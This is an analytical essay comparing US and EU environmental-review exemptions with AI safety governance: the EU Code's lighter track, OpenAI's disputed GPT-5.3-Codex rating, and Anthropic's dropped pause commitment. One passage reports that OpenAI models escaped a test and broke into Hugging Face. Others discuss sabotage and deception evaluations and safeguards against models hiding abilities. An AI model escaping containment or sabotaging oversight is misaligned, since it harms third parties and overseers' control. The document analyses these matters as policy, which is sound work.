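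Most exclusions are sensible. Agencies routinely repave car parks, replace transformers and renew permits for existing buildings, and a 75-page assessment of each would take staff away from reviewing dams and mines. *NEPA by the Numbers*, a 2026 analysis by the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, found that exclusions covered 91% of energy-related federal actions. It used a national laboratory's collection of 120,000 NEPA documents, about 31,500 of which concerned energy.

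The 91% is a share of actions, so a small repair counts as much as a power station. Larger solar projects were more likely than small ones to get a fuller review, which the Clean Air Task Force took as a sign that agencies were using the tracks as Congress intended. The group warned that data from some key agencies were still limited, and it urged every agency to publish its exclusion decisions. Until they do, outsiders cannot check how carefully officials look for extraordinary circumstances.

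### A category drawn too widely

In 2003, after several bad fire seasons, the Forest Service created an exclusion for projects that remove wildfire fuel. It covered up to 1,000 acres of thinning and up to 4,500 acres of deliberate burning. In *Sierra Club v. Bosworth* (2007), the Ninth Circuit held that the agency had not justified the exclusion. The agency had decided to create it before collecting data on past projects, and the court would not accept evidence gathered to support a decision already made. The agency had also failed to consider the combined effects of many such projects. The court ordered it to stop using the exclusion until it had carried out a proper assessment.

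Checking each project for extraordinary circumstances cannot easily correct for an exempt category that is too broad. An official reviewing 900 acres of thinning asks whether anything about the site is unusual. If thinning projects of that size ordinarily do significant harm, the official can find nothing unusual and approve the project.

### A category applied without a record

*California v. Norton* (2002) concerned 36 undeveloped oil leases off the California coast. The Interior Department extended them in 1999, when they would otherwise have expired, without an environmental study. It relied on an exclusion, but its files from the time didn't show that anyone had considered whether the exclusion applied.

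The Ninth Circuit held that an agency must make that decision when it acts, and cannot supply its reasoning later in court. The judges accepted that a brief statement would often be enough. But the area included sea otters and a marine sanctuary, which was evidence that some of the listed exceptions might apply, so the department had to explain why they did not apply.

The exclusion may have been sound, but without a record, a judge cannot tell whether the official checked the site and found no problem or never checked it.

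### The exclusion for BP's Macondo well

In April 2009 the Minerals Management Service, then the federal regulator of offshore drilling, approved BP's plan to explore for oil at the Macondo site in the Gulf of Mexico. It used an exclusion from detailed environmental review that dated from the 1980s, before drilling in very deep water was common. On 20 April 2010 the well blew out, killing 11 workers on the Deepwater Horizon rig. Oil flowed for 87 days, and the government estimated the total at about 4.9 million barrels.

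The regulator had written impact statements for its leasing programme and for groups of lease sales in the Gulf, and it expected those to cover the individual wells. But they assumed far smaller spills than BP's own plan, which gave a worst case of 162,000 barrels a day and asserted that the company could respond to it. Because the exclusion applied, nobody had to test that assertion in an environmental review of the well.

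The problem was the word "normally" in the definition of an exclusion. Exploration wells normally did little harm, since nearly all are drilled without a disaster. But if one well in several thousand ruins a coastline, it can account for most of the damage the whole category ever does, and an agency that looks only at the usual outcome will miss that risk.

A full statement might not have prevented the blowout. The Supreme Court held in *Robertson*, the ski resort case, that NEPA does not require a worst-case analysis. The regulations then in force required an impact statement to consider unlikely catastrophes where credible science supported the concern, but the well needed no statement, so this requirement did not apply. In August 2010, the Interior Department restricted the exclusion for deepwater drilling.

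### The recent widening of exclusions

Agencies can borrow from one another's lists of exclusions, and they now write their own procedures under fewer common rules because the repeal of the White House's regulations took effect in April 2025. The Department of Homeland Security published a draft of its new procedures on 18 November 2026. According to *DHS NEPA Procedures* (Greene, 2026), officials would begin every review by looking for an exclusion that fits, and the department expects to use exclusions more often. The draft was not final at the end of November, and it does not show that any harmful project has escaped review.

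Court decisions offer little evidence about how agencies are using this freedom. Danko and colleagues counted 32 substantive NEPA decisions by federal appeals courts in 2025, only two of which involved an exclusion. One concerned only the remedy. The other, *Center for a Sustainable Coast v. US Army Corps of Engineers*, was about a private dock on Cumberland Island, a national seashore in Georgia. The challengers argued that the Corps could not use its exclusion for a project of that size. The Eleventh Circuit disagreed because the regulation allowed the shorter review where the Corps itself judged a project to be minor and without significant effects.

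The Forest Service's wildfire exclusion at least had an acreage limit that anyone could check. When an agency decides for itself what counts as minor, an opponent has to show that its judgement was unreasonable, which is much harder than showing that a project exceeds a limit. The small number of cases is weak evidence of how often agencies misuse exclusions, since few people will pay to appeal a decision about a project as small as a dock.

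### The EU Code's lighter track

Appendix 2 of the EU Code's safety chapter lets a signatory choose an older model as a "safe reference model" and argue that a new one is "similarly safe or safer", but the Code does not list harmless kinds of model. The signatory argues this separately for each risk, so a model might qualify for biological weapons but not for hacking. A likely candidate is a smaller, cheaper version of a model the company already sells. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, called the provision "a pretty broad ranging clause" and gave it as one reason the Code concentrates on the most advanced models.

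Appendix 2.1 sets three conditions for a model to serve as a reference. First, the signatory must know the model well, which the appendix presumes if the signatory built the model or has all the information a full assessment would need, including the weights. Second, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable. Third, the model must either have gone through the full risk assessment, with a report sent to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code was published.

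Appendix 2.2 then sets the tests for the new model. The model passes only if the signatory has looked for ways it could cause the harm in question and foresees none that differ materially from the reference model's. A model that scores no better on hacking questions but can operate a computer for hours might fail this test, because it makes a new kind of attack possible.

The new model must also score no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on every relevant "light-weight" benchmark. These benchmarks are quick tests, but they must be state of the art. However, the Code lets the signatory disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk.

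Under the last test, a catch-all, the signatory must know of no difference in design, abilities, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably and materially raise the risk, and must have no other reasonable grounds for concern. This test plays roughly the same role as extraordinary circumstances under NEPA. Throughout, the signatory must leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge.

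### What quick benchmarks can miss

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives an idea of how much depends on the choice of benchmark. It compares this coding model with its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on three hacking tests.

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Professional hacking puzzles | About equal | About equal |
| Finding and exploiting flaws in web applications | 87% | 90% |
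| Long attacks on simulated networks | 8 of 15 scenarios | 12 of 15 scenarios |

OpenAI ran 34 challenges in the web application test, so the three-point gap equals about one challenge. A company that used only the puzzles and the web test as its quick benchmarks could reasonably describe the new model as similar to the old one. The difference was clear on the longer exercises, and OpenAI gave the new model a higher risk rating for hacking than any of its earlier models had received.

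OpenAI did not use the Code's lighter track for this comparison. If it had tried to, the results from the simulated networks would have counted as grounds for concern under the catch-all. But a signatory can consider such results only if it has run the longer tests, so the catch-all works best when the company has already done more than the quick benchmarks require.

### Which duties fall away

A model on the lighter track still needs an assessment. The exemptions mostly affect people outside the company.

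| Duty | On the lighter track |
|---|---|
| The signatory's own full risk assessment before release | Remains |
| Model report to the AI Office | Remains, with reasons for using the track |
| Tests by independent evaluators before release | Falls away |
| Free access for independent evaluators after release | Falls away |
| Updated report at least every six months for the most capable models | Falls away if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
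| Published summary of the model report | Falls away |
| Published summary of the safety framework | Falls away if all the signatory's models qualify |

Each six-monthly update to the report must rest on a full assessment. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, therefore treats the exemption as freeing the developer from repeating that assessment every six months. METR wrote the template for a hypothetical developer, so it is not evidence that any company has used the exemption.

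This makes the track closer to an environmental assessment than to a categorical exclusion. The signatory must give the AI Office a justification for each condition it relies on, which addresses the concern in *Norton* about missing records. However, the public may never see that justification, and no outside tester has to try to disprove it.

The Code also exempts any model from its security commitment if the weights of a more capable model are free to download, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker one.

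### Whether one exempt model can vouch for the next

Suppose a company puts model A through the full process, including tests by outside evaluators. Model B is slightly more capable and qualifies for the lighter track by comparison with A. The company then wants to release model C through the lighter track by comparing it with B.

The Code does not expressly forbid this. On a plain reading, B meets Appendix 2.1's requirements for a reference because the company has fully assessed it and the AI Office has its report. The company could then continue to D and E with a minor increase each time, like the small releases in the earlier example. It would test every model itself, but no outside evaluator would have to test any model after A.

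Another passage supports the opposite reading. If a reference model loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another or to complete the "previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment for the model that relied on it. This implies that a model on the lighter track has not completed the full assessment, in which case B cannot serve as a reference for C.

The stricter reading fits better with the Code's aim of assessing and reducing risk. It is also easier to apply, since each model would be compared with one that had been through every step, so small increases in risk would be counted together. Under the looser reading, the main protection is that the AI Office receives a report on every model in the chain and can add up the increases. Requiring outside tests of any reference model in the Code would settle which reading applies, but it would also prevent most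 models from before the Code from serving as reference models.

### Models from before the Code

A model that was on the market before 10 July 2025 can be a reference even if nobody assessed it to the Code's standard. Without this rule, the track would have had almost no reference models at the start. Months of public use also provide some evidence of safety, since somebody might have noticed if the model had helped people cause serious harm. But that evidence is weak if nobody tested the model thoroughly, and a new model judged safe by comparison relies on the same weak evidence.

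The D.C. Circuit dealt with a similar problem in *Marin Audubon Society v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2024). Two agencies had used a categorical exclusion to approve a plan for sightseeing flights over national parks near San Francisco. They reasoned that the plan would change little because it kept flights at about their existing level. But the agencies had allowed the existing flights under interim permissions, without studying their effects. The court held that the agencies could not use those flights as the baseline.

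The Code's allowance for older models does limited damage because AI has advanced so quickly. A new model that scores no higher than one from early 2025 would be far behind the best models of December 2026. It could still be dangerous, but it would add little to what people can already obtain. The allowance matters much more if one exempt model can be used to justify exempting another, because a company could then build a chain of exemptions starting from a model that never had a full assessment.

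### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex, whose system card OpenAI published on 5 February 2026, was the first model that the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. A High model removes obstacles that now limit cyberattacks, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, but applied the rating as a precaution because the model had passed the thresholds on all three hacking tests and the company could not rule out the ability. The rating brought in safeguards against misuse, including automated monitoring of conversations and identity checks for some users.

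The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that under the framework a High cybersecurity rating also required safeguards against the model itself going wrong, for instance by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before release. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a developer that breaks its own framework could also be breaking state law.

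OpenAI had written in a note in the system card that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that any internal use of a High model required these safeguards. It said it had meant to require them only when high hacking ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that it had no evidence GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that OpenAI was confident it had complied with SB 53 and that internal experts had confirmed the finding on autonomy.

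This rule is reasonable, because a model that loses track of its task after an hour is less likely to steal its own weights or quietly sabotage months of research, however well it can hack. Exempting such models could be as sensible as exempting short access roads. But the evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex belonged in the exempt group was weak. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal.

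Other results in the system card were mixed. In the simulated networks, OpenAI saw signs of better long-horizon autonomy. The US federal testing centre found that the model was still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. But the model solved none of the multi-stage attack challenges set by Irregular, an outside security company, and OpenAI judged it to be below the level of a good mid-career research engineer. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that the model was more capable of sabotage than earlier models but had low rates of covert deception. Apollo used short sabotage tasks and instructed the model to carry out the sabotage.

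OpenAI also treated its two uncertainties differently. It assumed the model had High hacking ability because it could not rule that out, but it assumed the model lacked long-range autonomy even though it could not measure that well. If it had assumed the model had both, even its own reading of the framework would have required the extra safeguards. OpenAI might reply that its experts were more confident about autonomy than about hacking, but it published little that would let an outsider check.

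OpenAI's existing monitoring would not have filled the gap either. The company reviewed its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it accepted that this would not meet the standard for a formal report on internal safeguards.

Critics also disputed the ambiguity. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that if the rule really was unclear, the company should have clarified it before the release.

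### The same reading under *California v. Norton*

Suppose OpenAI had been a federal agency and long-range autonomy had been the test for an exclusion. *Norton* requires an agency to decide, when it acts, that an exclusion applies, and to leave some record of that decision. OpenAI would do fairly well on this point, because it gave its reasons in the system card it published for the release rather than inventing them later for a lawsuit.

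The timing is harder to defend for internal use, which the disputed safeguards were meant to cover. Staff normally start using a model before the public does, so a judge would want to see what OpenAI had written down when its staff first got access. A document from release day would not show that.

*Norton* also requires an agency to give an explanation when there is evidence that an exception might apply. The testing centre's finding about tens of hours of progress is evidence of this kind. OpenAI reported it in one part of the card and concluded in another that it had no evidence of long-range autonomy, without reconciling the two. There may be a good explanation, since a model can keep working on a hacking problem for days and still be unable to run a secret operation inside a company, but an agency would have had to provide it.

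A larger difficulty is that OpenAI set out its condition clearly only in the document that applied it, whereas the exclusion in *Norton* existed in writing before the Interior Department relied on it. Even if the company had always meant the rule this way, nobody outside could have relied on that meaning. American courts sometimes defer to an agency's reading of its own rules, but under *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) the rule must be genuinely ambiguous and the reading must reflect the agency's considered judgement. A private company could not count on this doctrine, because it protects agencies.

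A court applying *Norton* strictly would probably have sent the decision back for a better explanation. After the Supreme Court's 2025 ruling on deference, an agency with the same record might well win.

### What happened after February

In February the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. As of early December 2026, there had been no public ruling on the allegation.

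OpenAI meanwhile changed which document serves as its framework under SB 53. In May it published the *Frontier Governance Framework* for that purpose and kept the Preparedness Framework as a separate statement of its own approach. The new document has three tiers for hacking, and the middle one closely matches the old definition of High. It also has tiers for loss of control, most of which OpenAI described as exploratory. The company promised to match its safeguards to a model's capability and not to deploy a model whose remaining risk was unacceptable. An outsider would find it harder to show a breach of that promise than of a rule tying named safeguards to a High rating.

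In September, the Midas Project made a new complaint, alleging at least three breaches of SB 53 that year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of the new framework's risk categories. Instead, it had rated the models under the Preparedness Framework, which according to the group has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied. This complaint is easier to check than the one in February, because anyone can look for the tiers in the system cards.

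By then OpenAI had asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the request came after the company's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 15 November the state sued OpenAI. According to the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the company had misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

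The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, a claim similar to the one the Midas Project made in February. But the suit centres on the July attack on Hugging Face, which involved later, experimental models. The state brought it under California's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, so the case may never settle what the Preparedness Framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex.

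## Emergency waivers and compressed deadlines

An agency can also skip or shorten an environmental study when there is no time to wait for it, even if everyone expects the project to do harm. When a wildfire is moving towards a town, the Forest Service cuts a firebreak through the trees the same day, and hardly anyone thinks it should first spend a year on an environmental assessment. The disputes are about emergencies that last for years, and about officials who declare an emergency and then use it to approve projects they already favoured.

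### Postponing a review, replacing it and waiving it

People use the phrase "emergency exemption" for three different things. One is postponing the review. Under an Interior Department rule, 43 C.F.R. 46.150, an official can act before the review if the action is needed to control the immediate effects of an emergency and prevent harm to life, property or important natural, cultural or historic resources. The official must record the decision in writing. Anything that can wait, such as turning an emergency firebreak into a permanent road, goes through ordinary review.

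An agency may instead replace the review with "alternative arrangements", such as a shorter document or a promise to finish the study by a certain date. If the action would have significant effects, the White House's Council on Environmental Quality must agree to the arrangements. Agencies have used emergency procedures case by case, for example to round up wild horses after a fire had destroyed their habitat and to deal with floods, disease outbreaks and oil spills (Kranz, 2026, *One year of Trump's "Energy Emergency" in Context and in Court*).

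A waiver removes the duty to assess environmental impact altogether, and only Congress can authorise one. NEPA has no emergency clause, so, as Kranz points out, an agency cannot use its own regulations to excuse itself from the Act.

Congress did authorise a waiver for barriers on the Mexican border. A 1996 immigration law, broadened in 2005, lets the Secretary of Homeland Security set aside any legal requirement, including NEPA, that the secretary thinks would slow construction. The secretary doesn't have to show an emergency. Opponents can bring only constitutional claims, have 60 days to file them, and can appeal only to the Supreme Court. Administrations of both parties have used the power, and nobody has to do the skipped environmental study afterwards. Lawsuits over the wall continue on other grounds. In November 2026 the Supreme Court let construction resume in Big Bend National Park,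 finding that the judge who stopped it probably lacked the authority to do so, according to Law360's *Supreme Court Lets DHS Resume Big Bend Wall Project*.

Congress openly removed the duty to assess under the border waiver, so the waiver is not circumvention. Alternative arrangements are easier to abuse because the duty remains and the agency still produces a document with the right title.

### A car plant, an air base and naval sonar

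In 1980 General Motors offered to build a plant in Detroit if the city cleared a site on the company's timetable. This meant demolishing a neighbourhood of several thousand people. The White House council let federal funding, relocation and demolition go ahead before the city had finished an environmental impact statement. Residents sued, and in *Crosby v. Young* (1981) a federal trial judge accepted that the risk of losing the plant was an emergency.

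Another trial judge did the same in *Valley Citizens for a Safe Environment v. Vest* (1991). The Air Force had begun flying large transport planes at night from a base in Massachusetts to supply the Gulf War, although it had told residents in an earlier impact statement that it would not routinely fly them at night. The judge deferred to the military and the council.

The two cases differ more than their results suggest. The Massachusetts base had no control over when Iraq invaded Kuwait. In Detroit, the company that wanted the site also set the deadline, and residents could not get their houses back if the study later came out against the plant. *Crosby* is therefore the more useful precedent for an agency that wants to treat an economic problem as an emergency.

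In 2008, the Navy tried to use an emergency waiver for a planned series of sonar exercises off southern California. Its environmental assessment had found no significant impact, but a trial judge restricted the exercises to protect whales. The White House council then approved alternative arrangements, treating the judge's restrictions as the emergency. The Ninth Circuit rejected this reasoning. It contrasted the Navy's long-planned training with the federal response to Hurricane Katrina, which could not have been planned in advance.

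In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court reversed, holding that the trial judge had given too little weight to the Navy's need for realistic training when deciding whether to restrict it. The majority did not decide whether there had been an emergency, so the Ninth Circuit's reasoning still has some persuasive value, but it does not bind anyone. Justice Ginsburg wrote in dissent that the council had no power to excuse an agency from the Act.

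### The Doel reactors in Belgium

The European Union's EIA Directive has its own exemption for exceptional cases. In 2015, Belgium passed a law extending the life of two nuclear reactors at Doel, near Antwerp, by ten years. It did so without an environmental assessment, although the extension involved about €700 million of work. Belgium argued that it needed the electricity.

In case C-411/17 (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Belgium should have assessed the extension before passing the law. A country can use the exemption to protect its electricity supply only if it shows that a shortage is reasonably probable and that the project is too urgent for an assessment. Even then, it must consider another form of assessment and tell the public and the European Commission why it used the exemption.

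The court set a stricter condition for national courts to keep the unlawful extension in force. They could do so only if cancelling it would create a genuine and serious threat of power cuts that the country could not avoid by other means, and only for as long as it took to correct the omission. Belgium's constitutional court annulled the law in 2020 but left it in effect until the end of 2022 at the latest to give the government time to carry out the assessment it had skipped, and the reactors kept running in the meantime.

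### Reviews in 14 and 28 days

President Trump declared a national energy emergency on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He used the National Emergencies Act, which does not define an emergency or require particular findings. A declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and Congress can end one over a president's objection only with enough votes to override a veto. The declaration can make powers in other laws available to agencies, but it gives them no new powers by itself.

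On 23 April 2025 the Interior Department, which manages much of the country's public land, announced alternative arrangements for energy and mineral projects. The department relied on 43 C.F.R. 46.150 and did not ask for public comment on them, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Interior Released Emergency Permitting Procedures for Fossil Fuel and Critical Minerals Projects*. The deadlines are about one twenty-sixth as long as the normal ones.

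| Step | Ordinary review at Interior | Emergency procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental assessment | About one year | About 14 days, with no duty to seek comment |
| Environmental impact statement | About two years | About 28 days |
| Comment period for an impact statement | 30 days where practicable | About 10 days |

According to the Environmental Law Institute's *Fast-Tracking of Seabed Mining Activities under U.S. Law* (2026), an agency preparing an impact statement publishes a notice, takes comments, holds a public meeting, and then writes and publishes the final statement. It need not publish a draft, so people comment before there is any analysis to respond to. The Interior Department has since made some offshore mining eligible for this process as well.

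Applicants must opt in to the emergency procedure in writing. If the mining company's road crossed Interior's land instead of a national forest, and the mine produced uranium, the company could choose between a one-year assessment and a two-week one. In two weeks, the agency could use any existing trout surveys, but it could not monitor the two streams through a spawning season.

The rule's wording matters because it binds Interior. In April 2025, Columbia Law School's *Interior Clears a Path for Fossil Fuel Development without Environmental Review* pointed out that the rule restricted alternative arrangements to actions "necessary to control the immediate impacts of the emergency". Interior later rescinded most of its NEPA regulations but kept an emergency rule. The version that the Environmental Law Institute quoted in June 2026 covers actions that address "imminent threats to life, property,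 or important natural, cultural, or historic resources". This wording is hardly broader than the old wording and may be narrower.

### Velvet-Wood, Wildcat and Black Butte

Interior approved the Velvet-Wood uranium and vanadium mine in Utah on 23 May 2025, 11 days after announcing that it would use the emergency procedure. Kranz reports that the mine had been inactive since 1988, and that definite plans to reopen it emerged only in 2025, ten years after it last changed hands. The agency published no draft, took no public comments and gave local tribes a week to respond. In the assessment, it recorded the tribes' concerns about water contamination, cultural sites, uranium transport and the emergency procedure itself, but did not explain what it had done about them. Construction began that November, more than five months after the approval.

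On 3 July 2025, Interior approved expanding the Wildcat facility, also in Utah, where trucks transfer waxy crude oil to trains. The expansion would raise its capacity from 20,000 to 100,000 barrels a day. The agency again published no draft and held no comment period. Staff wrote in the assessment that consultation with tribes was "ongoing", but the agency issued its decision the same day, so anything the tribes said later could hardly have affected it.

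Interior completed a full environmental impact statement for the Black Butte coal mine in Wyoming in 28 days. Officials took comments at the start and answered them briefly. The expansion gives the company access to more than 9 million tons of federal coal. The mine should keep producing until 2039, so the review covered about 14 years of mining.

A fast review can still be good, because an old mine may already have years of data and much of an ordinary two-year review is waiting time. But the pace makes it hard for anyone outside the agency to find a mistake before the decision, and in these three cases the public never saw a draft.

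### The government's case for urgency

The Department of the Interior (2025) argued that slow permitting itself endangered the economy, national security and foreign policy. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said the country "cannot afford to wait" and that energy and minerals were essential to military readiness. In the declaration, President Trump had blamed high prices on inadequate supply and infrastructure, accused hostile foreign powers of exploiting American dependence on imported energy, and predicted demand from new technology would soon make the shortage much worse.

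The better version of this argument is that energy projects take so long that officials have to approve them before a shortage begins. If a shortage will arrive in five years and a mine takes four years to open, officials have to approve the mine now. *Crosby* also provides precedent for treating an economic problem as an emergency, as does 2024 guidance from the White House council, which listed economic crises alongside floods and wildfires.

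However, this is an argument for shorter reviews in general, which Congress already chose in 2023 when it set the one-year and two-year limits. A shortage five years away leaves time for a one-year assessment.

### The objections

The main objection is that the projects do not fit the rule, because opening a coal seam that will produce until 2039 does not control the immediate effects of an emergency. Columbia Law School compared Interior's procedures with the arrangements the White House council had previously approved, and found that only two of those concerned economic crises. They were the Detroit plant and aerial spraying in 1990 against fruit flies that had done $800 million of damage to Californian farms. Each dealt with one defined problem, while Interior's procedures are available to a whole class of projects for as long as the declaration lasts.

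The right to opt in also weakens the government's claim of an emergency. If the country needs a particular mine urgently, the owner's preference for a slower review should not matter. Interior might reply that some companies prefer a fuller study because it is easier to defend in court, and that forcing a fast one on them could cause more delay. That may well be true, but the applicant is still deciding whether its own project is an emergency.

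Critics also point out that the procedures do not cover wind, solar or batteries. In the week before announcing them, Interior had ordered work to stop on Empire Wind, an offshore wind farm already under construction. President Trump did mention the problem of supply that varies with the weather, which would give some reason to exclude wind and solar, but it is much harder to explain why officials facing a shortage would halt a partly built power project.

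Finally, nothing marks the end of the emergency. Kranz contrasts this with a power station at Yorktown, Virginia, which the Energy Department kept open through repeated emergency orders from 2017 until March 2019. The grid operator had asked for the orders because it was waiting for a new transmission line. When the line was ready, the operator told the department and the orders stopped.

### Where the lawsuits stand

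Fifteen states sued in federal court in Washington State on 9 May 2025. The Washington State Office of the Attorney General called the emergency fake and accused agencies of skipping or shortening legally required reviews. The first complaint concerned water permits, endangered species and historic sites. The states added Interior and its NEPA procedures in January 2026 (Clark, 2026, *Blue states sue Interior for bypassing NEPA, ESA*).

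In March, the government asked the judge to dismiss the case. Its lawyers argued that the states had alleged nothing a court could review (Goldberg 2026, *White House Says Fight Over Energy Emergency Order Is DOA*) and had not shown any loss of their procedural rights (E&E News, *Blue states urge court not to end lawsuit against Trump energy emergency*). West Virginia and 16 other states (2026) filed a brief supporting the government.

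The judge was still considering the motion in October. Law360's *States' Suit Over Trump Energy EO Sparks Broader Questions* quoted him on the difficulty of "a single executive directive that sets in motion hundreds of agency decisions." If challengers must fight each project separately, many will be built before anyone has the money or standing to sue. But a challenge to the directive itself would require a judge to rule on projects whose details are not yet before the court.

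*Oregon-California Trails Association v. Hogan* has gone further. It concerns a 226-mile power line that a public utility wants to build in the Nebraska Sandhills. It arose from the same declaration but is about historic preservation rather than NEPA. A federal rule allows a shorter consultation on historic sites, with seven days for comment, if a project is "an essential and immediate response" to a declared emergency.

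The regional grid organisation had identified the need for the line in 2012. In 2020, a judge partly cancelled an earlier federal permit that allowed the project to harm an endangered beetle. The Fish and Wildlife Service began a new consultation on historic sites in 2023 and continued it for seven months after the president declared the emergency. In August 2025, the utility asked for the emergency procedure. The service approved the request in January 2026, ended the consultation, and limited the tribes' role to watching construction at five places along the route.

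*Order on Petitioners' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, 8 June 2026) rejected most of the challengers' arguments. Judge Nina Wang held that courts could not second-guess the president's declaration. She also let the Advisory Council on Historic Preservation extend the emergency procedure indefinitely, although that procedure normally applies only to projects carried out within 30 days of a declaration.

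But she found that the service had probably broken the law by never explaining why this line was an essential and immediate response. Its five-page approval letter did not discuss the question. Her reasoning is close to that in *California v. Norton*, where the Interior Department had no record of deciding that an exclusion applied.

The judge suspended the approval and the beetle permit but did not stop construction as a whole, because the federal duty arose only from the permit. She required the challengers to post a $5,000 bond. The utility had asked for a bond large enough to cover all or a meaningful part of its losses, which it estimated at more than $100 million.

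The utility later asked her to lift the order, saying that a supplemental memo now explained why the line was essential (Law360's *Nebraska Utility Seeks To Lift Block On Power Line Permit*). The Rosebud Sioux Tribe and conservation groups replied that the government had again ignored important aspects of the problem (Law360's *Tribe, Enviros Say Utility Flouted Nebraska Power Line Block*). If a memo is enough, the ruling will have delayed the government by some months and made it write a few pages of explanation. The rule will have a real limit if the judge examines whether a line planned since 2012 can be an immediate response to a declaration made in 2025.

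The government has lost more clearly over power stations. On 23 May 2025, the Energy Department ordered the Campbell coal plant in Michigan to stay open, eight days before it was due to close, and then kept renewing the 90-day order. The first order alone cost a net $53 million. The department used a section of the Federal Power Act that lists causes of an emergency, such as a sudden rise in demand. In September 2026 the D.C. Circuit held that the department had exceeded its authority. *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep* (Howland, 2026) quotes the judges as saying that the department's reading of "emergency" "invites frequent federal interventions that are unsupported by the statute".

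That ruling shows that judges who will not question a president's declaration may still enforce the conditions in the law that an agency uses to act on it. It does not settle whether the 14-day reviews are lawful, because Interior's procedures depend on a different text, which Interior wrote itself.

### When a rival's release excuses weaker safeguards

AI developers have no equivalent of 43 C.F.R. 46.150. They usually point to competitors to explain why they cannot wait. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to lower its own requirements for a type of risk if another developer released a model with High or Critical capabilities in that area without comparable safeguards.

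Under its own conditions, OpenAI had to confirm rigorously that the rival had done this, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. It also had to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to support that claim. The company could not rely on this clause alone to excuse a breach of the separate framework it now uses to comply with California law.

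The clause relaxes safeguards but, unlike an emergency waiver of EIA, keeps the duty to test. The reasons also differ, since an agency skips a study because waiting would do harm, whereas OpenAI would drop a safeguard because it no longer prevented much harm. If anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from an unprotected model, blocking the same help in ChatGPT protects fewer people.

This reasoning can be sound for one company and still lead to a poor result for the industry. Suppose three developers each have safeguards that stop 95 percent of dangerous requests, and a fourth releases an equally capable model that stops 40 percent. Under a clause like OpenAI's, each of the three could argue for lowering its own rate to 45 percent. They would still be more careful than the fourth developer, but all four models would answer more than half of the dangerous requests. The condition about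 overall risk should prevent this, provided each company counts what the others are likely to do as well as its own small contribution.

Measuring risk relative to what a rival has already done has a similar weakness. In *Marin Audubon*, the D.C. Circuit rejected a baseline of unstudied park flights. A rival's unprotected model is the same kind of baseline, because its release may be something that someone should have assessed.

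OpenAI would decide whether the conditions were met. It would also have to announce the change, giving outsiders a chance to object, which is better than the five-page letter in Nebraska. But the clause set no date for restoring the safeguards and did not require OpenAI to restore them if the rival fixed its model. The clause is not evidence that OpenAI has used it.

### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

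Anthropic went further in February 2026 by changing the commitment itself. Under its earlier Responsible Scaling Policy, it had promised not to deploy a model that passed a capability threshold until the required safeguards were ready, and to pause training as a last resort. Version 3 removed the promise to pause even if other companies did not.

Anthropic gave several reasons for replacing its old commitment. If one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would determine how fast the industry moved, and the one that stopped could no longer do safety research on the best models. Tests had been less decisive than Anthropic had hoped, so it was often unclear whether a model had passed a threshold. Governments had done little, and a single company could not achieve some of the strongest security measures. Instead, Anthropic separated the steps it would take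 by itself from those it thought the whole industry should take, and it promised regular public reports on risk.

The argument about competitors is serious. A pause by one company might delay a dangerous technology by only a few months, and a company that privately knows it will not pause does better to admit it. But the promise was supposed to matter under competition. Anthropic had rivals when it made the commitment, and a promise to stop has little value if it applies only when stopping would not put the company at a disadvantage. The October 2024 version already gave the company a narrower way to deal with the problem, by allowing it to consider weaker safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones.

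This was an open change to a voluntary policy, and Anthropic did not skip a test or hide a result. In environmental law it most resembles the White House's repeal of the government-wide NEPA regulations. The emergency cases still help in judging Anthropic's reasons for the change. Anthropic alone decided that conditions had changed enough to justify the new policy. The competitive pressure it described will probably last as long as the AI industry does. An agency can finish a postponed study after a flood, but a company cannot go back after a release and take a pause that would have given it time to build safeguards first.

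### Less time for testing

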